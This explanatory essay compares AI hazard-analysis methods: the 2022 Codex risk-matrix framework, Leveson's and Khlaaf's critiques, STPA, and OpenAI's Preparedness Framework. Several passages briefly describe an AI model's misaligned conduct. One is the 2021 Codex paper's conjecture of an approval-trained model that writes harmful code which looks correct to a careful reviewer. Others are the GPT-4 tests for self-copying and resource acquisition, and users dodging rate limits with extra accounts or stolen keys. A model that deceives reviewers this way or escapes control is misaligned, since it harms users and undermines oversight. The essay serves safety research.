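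### Leveson's case against the risk matrix

The 2022 paper cites a prominent critic of the risk matrix, a grid of severity against likelihood. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), Leveson argues that likelihood is "impossible to predict with any accuracy". Engineers usually estimate it from past accidents, but these are a poor guide because engineers build new systems when the old ones no longer meet their needs, and people keep changing how they use them. The problem was extreme for Codex, which had almost no accident record.

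Her other technical complaints concern the grid. The grades have an order but no fixed distances between them, so sophisticated calculations are impossible. Different analysts put the same event in different boxes, and changing the size of the boxes can change the ranking. Events with catastrophic results and low estimated frequency tend to get less attention than they deserve, which is especially worrying when the estimates are poor. The weapons hazard, rated 1E, is an event of this kind.

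Leveson also describes two cases from practice. The official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter considered failures one at a time and assumed that the crew would respond correctly. She and her colleagues reanalysed the helicopter with STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis), which looks for unsafe interactions even when every component works. They found realistic routes to failures that the official assessment had dismissed as improbable. In the second case, a naval vessel went into service based on its official assessment and collided with a nuclear submarine within two months. The STPA analysis had identified a similar scenario, but the vessel's managers had ignored it. Leveson calls her evidence anecdotal, and it comes from advocates of STPA. She also knew of no scientific evaluation showing that risk matrices are accurate.

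Khlaaf and colleagues list buggy completions from Codex as one hazard and programmers "falling asleep at the wheel" as another. Buggy completions do most of their harm when programmers aren't checking the code carefully, so a rating for either hazard alone will probably be too low.

Leveson would keep a modified matrix. She recommends grading hazards instead of component failures, as Khlaaf and colleagues do, but she would also redefine likelihood as the strength of the potential controls, a change their framework doesn't make. Under her definition, the weapons rating would depend on how well rate limits and similar measures could stop a determined user, which engineers can at least test. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) has since extended the criticism to most of safety engineering's tools, which she says are 50 to 70 years old and incomplete for systems that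 depend heavily on computers.

The best defence of the Codex ratings is that they were meant for comparison. Khlaaf and colleagues write that the first ratings "help us understand how risks compare to each other" and whether a hazard is worth controlling. Leveson allows that a matrix can rank events, and the ranking here looks sensible for 2022. Buggy and biased code, which Codex was already producing, ranked above weapons that it could barely help to build. A team with limited time could have used that order without believing any of the probabilities. But this doesn't justify the decision table, which halts a product at 2B and lets executives keep it running at 2C. That rule requires an accurate distinction between "probable" and "occasional", and nobody had the data to make one for Codex.

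## How hazards are found and controlled, and how the framework was received

An analyst can rate a hazard only after someone has identified it. Khlaaf and colleagues looked for hazards in six categories, which they call hazard sources.

| Hazard source | One of the hazards |
|---|---|
| Applications | Codex speeds up the building of neural networks, which makes disinformation, deepfakes and surveillance cheaper |
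| Alignment | Codex suggests code that looks right but doesn't do what the user intended |
| System design and implementation | The interface gives users too much confidence in the model |
| Regulatory and legal oversight | Codex reproduces licensed code, and it is unclear who is liable |
| Defense and security | Malicious amateurs gain the means to build defense technology that only states had before |
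| Economic and environmental impacts | The tool mainly affects front-end developers, a more diverse group than most programmers, and so widens demographic gaps in the field |

Defense and security has no list of its own in the published results, so the example in that row comes from the applications list.

The headings distinguish hazards of building the model from hazards of using it. This is helpful because a developer can fix the first kind directly but depends on customers to fix much of the second. But the headings overlap. Insecure code appears both under applications, as something Codex suggests by accident, and under alignment, as the result of a buggy prompt.

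Overlap matters because the ratings depend on how finely hazards are divided. Koessler and Schuett (2023) warn in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a review of methods from other industries, that a more detailed description produces more hazards, each with a lower rating. Splitting one 2B hazard into several narrower ones rated 2C would change the decision from stopping operations to asking upper management, although the total risk would be the same.

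### Immediate and long-term controls

Khlaaf and colleagues sort their controls by how soon a developer could use them. Immediate controls were technically feasible in 2022. Long-term ones were open research problems or needed heavy investment over the life of the system.

Rate limits are an immediate control, and records of normal use help the developer spot suspicious volumes. Another immediate control is to hold back a suggestion until the user's intention is clear. For example, Codex should not complete "f" to "female", but it might reasonably suggest that word once the user has typed "fem".

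Long-term controls could include removing from the training data code libraries that make surveillance or deepfakes easier, and training classifiers to catch users who try to get around the removal. Developers could also train the model to ask about the unclear parts of a request instead of guessing.

The order of the 2022 list has little to do with how well each control works. Documentation comes first because any company can write it, although the military standard ranks such warnings near the bottom. One "immediate" control, using formal verification to remove unsafe completions, hardly suited Codex. Khlaaf and colleagues note that it wouldn't be viable for dynamically typed languages, which include Python and JavaScript.

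Khlaaf and colleagues call rate limits a "primary tool" for use until a developer is confident that it has dealt with the hazards, and accept that the limits will hold back some harmless projects. Koessler and Schuett point out that users can evade the limits by opening several accounts or stealing other people's access keys. The effectiveness of rate limits therefore depends on how well the developer can check who is making requests.

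Khlaaf and colleagues recommend choosing among controls using a principle from British safety regulation, that the remaining risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company weighs the safety benefit of each further measure against its cost. In British practice, the company must normally take the measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Applying the principle requires some idea of how much each control helps. Suppose a company can either highlight generated code or add a short delay between suggestions to encourage review. Highlighting takes little effort, while the delay annoys every user. The company can't tell whether the delay is worth it without knowing how many bad suggestions each measure would catch. Khlaaf and colleagues admit that the size of each control's effect was an open question, yet they write that the controls "will still lessen the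 hazard of even the highest risks". That may well be true, but they give no measurements to support it.

### Khlaaf's criticism and the operational design domain

Khlaaf herself criticised the framework eight months later, in her 2023 paper, but she still thought the military standard was a better starting point than the methods other AI researchers had borrowed. One of those methods, failure modes and effects analysis, examines how each component can fail. It suits hardware, whose parts wear out at measurable rates, but software fails because of its design and fails again whenever the same conditions recur.

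She objected that the 2022 work didn't explain how to carry out the assessment across many applications, especially for general models such as GPT-3, and that its hazard sources were "too general to derive a systematic approach". An analyst who reads the heading "Applications" learns where to look for hazards, but not how to find them or tell when the search is complete.

She also questioned the term "red teaming", which the 2022 paper uses for checking controls. In cybersecurity, red teaming means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds. AI researchers use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs, which she thinks is closer to boundary or stress testing. A company that reports "red teaming" may therefore seem to have tested its defences when it has only sampled its model's answers.

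Khlaaf's remedy, the *operational design domain*, comes from self-driving cars. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow, so its developer has to state which conditions the safety claim covers. General-purpose models have no such boundary, so she would require a separate assessment for each intended use.

To make this work for AI, Khlaaf lists five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm can arise (the "vector"), protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at stake. The analyst chooses an application, goes through the entries in the other categories, and looks for hazards that arise from their combination.

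One of her examples is a neural network that classifies images of skin as cancerous or not:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard source | System design: model training |
| Hazard | The training data does not properly represent some groups |
| Trigger | Someone uses the classifier on non-white skin |
| Application | Human health |
| People | End user |
| Vector | Training data |
| Protected characteristic | Race |
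| Asset | Data |
| Possible effect | The classifier misses a cancer or labels it benign |
| Risk index | 2B |

The 2022 headings would have led an analyst only to "system design", with data provenance as a topic to consider. With the new fields, the analyst must ask whose data is missing and what happens to those people in a clinic. But the hazard source is still the first field, and Khlaaf keeps the 2022 list as a "preliminary breakdown". She leaves the columns for controls and the second rating blank in this example, so the example shows how to find a hazard but not how to reduce it.

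The method also creates a lot of work. Outside the application category, Khlaaf's main lists contain 8 kinds of people, 6 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets. Taking one item from each list gives 6,384 combinations for a single application. An experienced analyst would quickly dismiss most of them as irrelevant, but that choice again depends on the analyst's judgement.

The categories also don define the boundary of the domain. The skin-cancer entry lists race as relevant but doesn't specify the skin tones on which the classifier works. A developer could find that boundary by testing the classifier on each group. Alternatively, the developer could declare darker skin outside the domain, which would prevent some misdiagnoses if clinics complied but would deny the tool to patients with darker skin. The 2022 definitions count denial of an important service as a harm, so narrowing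 the domain can replace one hazard with another.

### Whether alignment is part of safety

The 2022 paper defines alignment as how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its users intend, and lists it as a source of hazards. In 2023 Khlaaf argued that alignment is a *system requirement*, a statement of what a system must do to satisfy someone's needs, and should not count as a subset of safety.

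In engineering, safety means preventing a system from harming people, property or the environment. A system can do exactly what someone wants and still cause harm. For example, a model that follows a user's intentions perfectly will write a program that secretly tracks a former partner if the user asks for one. Khlaaf's criticism also covers alignment with human values, which is how many researchers define the term. She argues that such values are subjective, and that a complex system built with good intentions can still do unforeseen damage. She worries that developers will show that a model behaves as intended and present this as evidence that it is safe.

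The 2021 Codex paper, by contrast, distinguishes a model that can't do what the user wants from one that can but doesn't. The first is incompetent and should improve with better training, while the second is misaligned. To demonstrate misalignment, researchers have to show that the model can give the better answer, for instance after a little extra training, and that it can tell whether the user wants that answer.

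The buggy-prompt experiment was meant to meet this test. Buggy examples reduced code quality more in larger models, so the 2021 paper treats misalignment as a problem that may get worse as models improve. It describes a highly capable model, trained to win users' approval, that writes code which looks good even on careful inspection but does something harmful. This was a conjecture about future models, and the paper considered significant harm from misalignment unlikely at the time.

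The two positions conflict less than the terminology suggests. Khlaaf's account of safety includes failures that occur while a system is working toward its intended purpose, and a buggy completion is one. Alignment can therefore remain on a list of hazard *sources*, even if a well-aligned model isn't necessarily safe. But her sharp separation of alignment from safety makes it easy to overlook the danger in the 2021 example. Several of the 2022 controls, such as highlighting generated code, rely on a programmer noticing what is wrong, so they would do little against code that looks right to a careful reviewer.

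### Finding hazards from a map of control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method Leveson prefers, offers a more structured way to search. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted it to AI and tried it on three systems. One was an early-warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies. It shows how the steps work:

1. The analyst names the losses to prevent, such as the death of a baby, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a wrong diagnosis.
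2. The analyst draws a map of who or what controls each part of the process, and what information comes back. A doctor, for example, receives an alert and decides whether to order a blood test.
3. For each action on the map, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe. Ordering the test too late is one possibility.
4. The analyst looks for reasons why that might happen. Perhaps the doctor doesn't understand what set off the alarm. The answers become safety requirements.

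An audit of the prediction model alone could find its accuracy acceptable and miss this hazard, because the harm comes from an imperfect alert together with a doctor who misreads or overtrusts it. The map also depends on the hospital's rules, because the alert is only information if doctors may ignore it, but the software in effect controls them if they must follow it.

For Copilot, the same approach would start with the programmer, who controls what enters the codebase. Accepting a suggestion without testing it would be an unsafe action. The analyst would then look for causes, such as a tight deadline, a misleading interface or an employer that measures how much generated code its staff accept. A control map would therefore connect overreliance with buggy completions, which the 2022 list treats separately.

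STPA ends with requirements and needs no estimate of likelihood, so it avoids the problem of rating hazards without data. But without those estimates, a company can't use it to decide which hazard to deal with first. A risk matrix at least ranks the hazards, even if the ranking is unreliable.

STPA is also slow. The study's lead author met two researchers every month for eight months to analyze an insulin-delivery system, and held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people to analyze image generators. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analysts' choices, and they did not test their version against the Codex framework. Koessler and Schuett report that specialists still dispute whether STPA finds more causes of accidents than older methods or just different ones.

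General-purpose models also make it hard to set the boundary of a hazard analysis. Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary for an image generator, because nobody could tell which hazards were controllable within it. They instead analysed the making and publishing of a particular output, such as a storyboard for a video. Khlaaf had reached much the same conclusion in a different way, arguing that the analyst needs a specific use.

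*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) extends the method to a product in which data scientists modify language models that call other software. The analysis checks whether each control action could be missing, wrong, mistimed, out of order, too long or cut short. The researchers found that language models work through this checklist effectively, which could reduce the labour, though people still have to review the results.

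### Citations and adoption

The 2022 framework seems to have had little direct uptake. Koessler and Schuett mention it in one clause of their literature review, as an application of preliminary hazard analysis to AI. They don't recommend that technique because they consider it "relatively superficial" and not very structured. Their criticism is of the general technique rather than the Codex paper, which adds a capability evaluation and a decision table, but it resembles Khlaaf's complaint about the hazard sources.

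Koessler and Schuett found more use for Khlaaf's 2023 version. They strongly recommend risk matrices and suggest that companies build on hers by adding a "global" category above "catastrophic", because her scale puts a single death and the loss of millions of lives in the same top category. Where likelihood is too uncertain, they suggest rating vulnerability instead, which depends largely on how good the controls are. They don't report that any company has followed these suggestions.

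Rismani and colleagues also cite the 2023 paper but not the 2022 one, and they build their method on Leveson's work. Other AI developers do not seem to have published assessments in the Codex format. A company could have used it privately, but there is no public evidence of that.

### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI's published assessments soon took other forms. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI gave an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, early access to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. According to Koessler and Schuett, OpenAI also asked professional forecasters how the timing of the launch would affect competition. They note that the GPT-4 safety report lists risks but explicitly doesn't present them as a taxonomy.

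Later that year OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework, a policy for the most serious risks from its models. The April 2025 version tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework's lowest threshold for concern is therefore far above the top of the Codex scale, which classifies a single death as catastrophic.

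OpenAI also uses a different decision rule, based on whether a model has reached a "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, or a "Critical" one, which could open new routes. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. OpenAI considers likelihood mainly when deciding which risks are plausible enough to track. Its policy has no equivalent of the twenty-cell table, and no rating such as 2B that requires the company to stop.

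OpenAI has applied these thresholds to the coding models that reuse the Codex name. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. This was the first of its models to receive that classification. The safety report for GPT-5-Codex, from September 2025, also describes controls on the product itself, such as running the agent in an isolated environment and restricting its internet access.

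Two of the three hazards rated in 2022, biased code and buggy completions, fall outside the Preparedness Framework's tracked areas unless they contribute to one of the extreme harms those areas cover. OpenAI can still test for them separately, but the Preparedness Framework doesn't compare them with cyberattacks on a common scale, which the 2022 table did. Both frameworks involve capability tests, but this doesn't show that one grew out of the other, since OpenAI's competitors also built their safety policies around such tests. Khlaaf and West's objection to capability tests also applies to the newer policy, because a High rating describes what a model can do, not whether its code is safe for a particular use.
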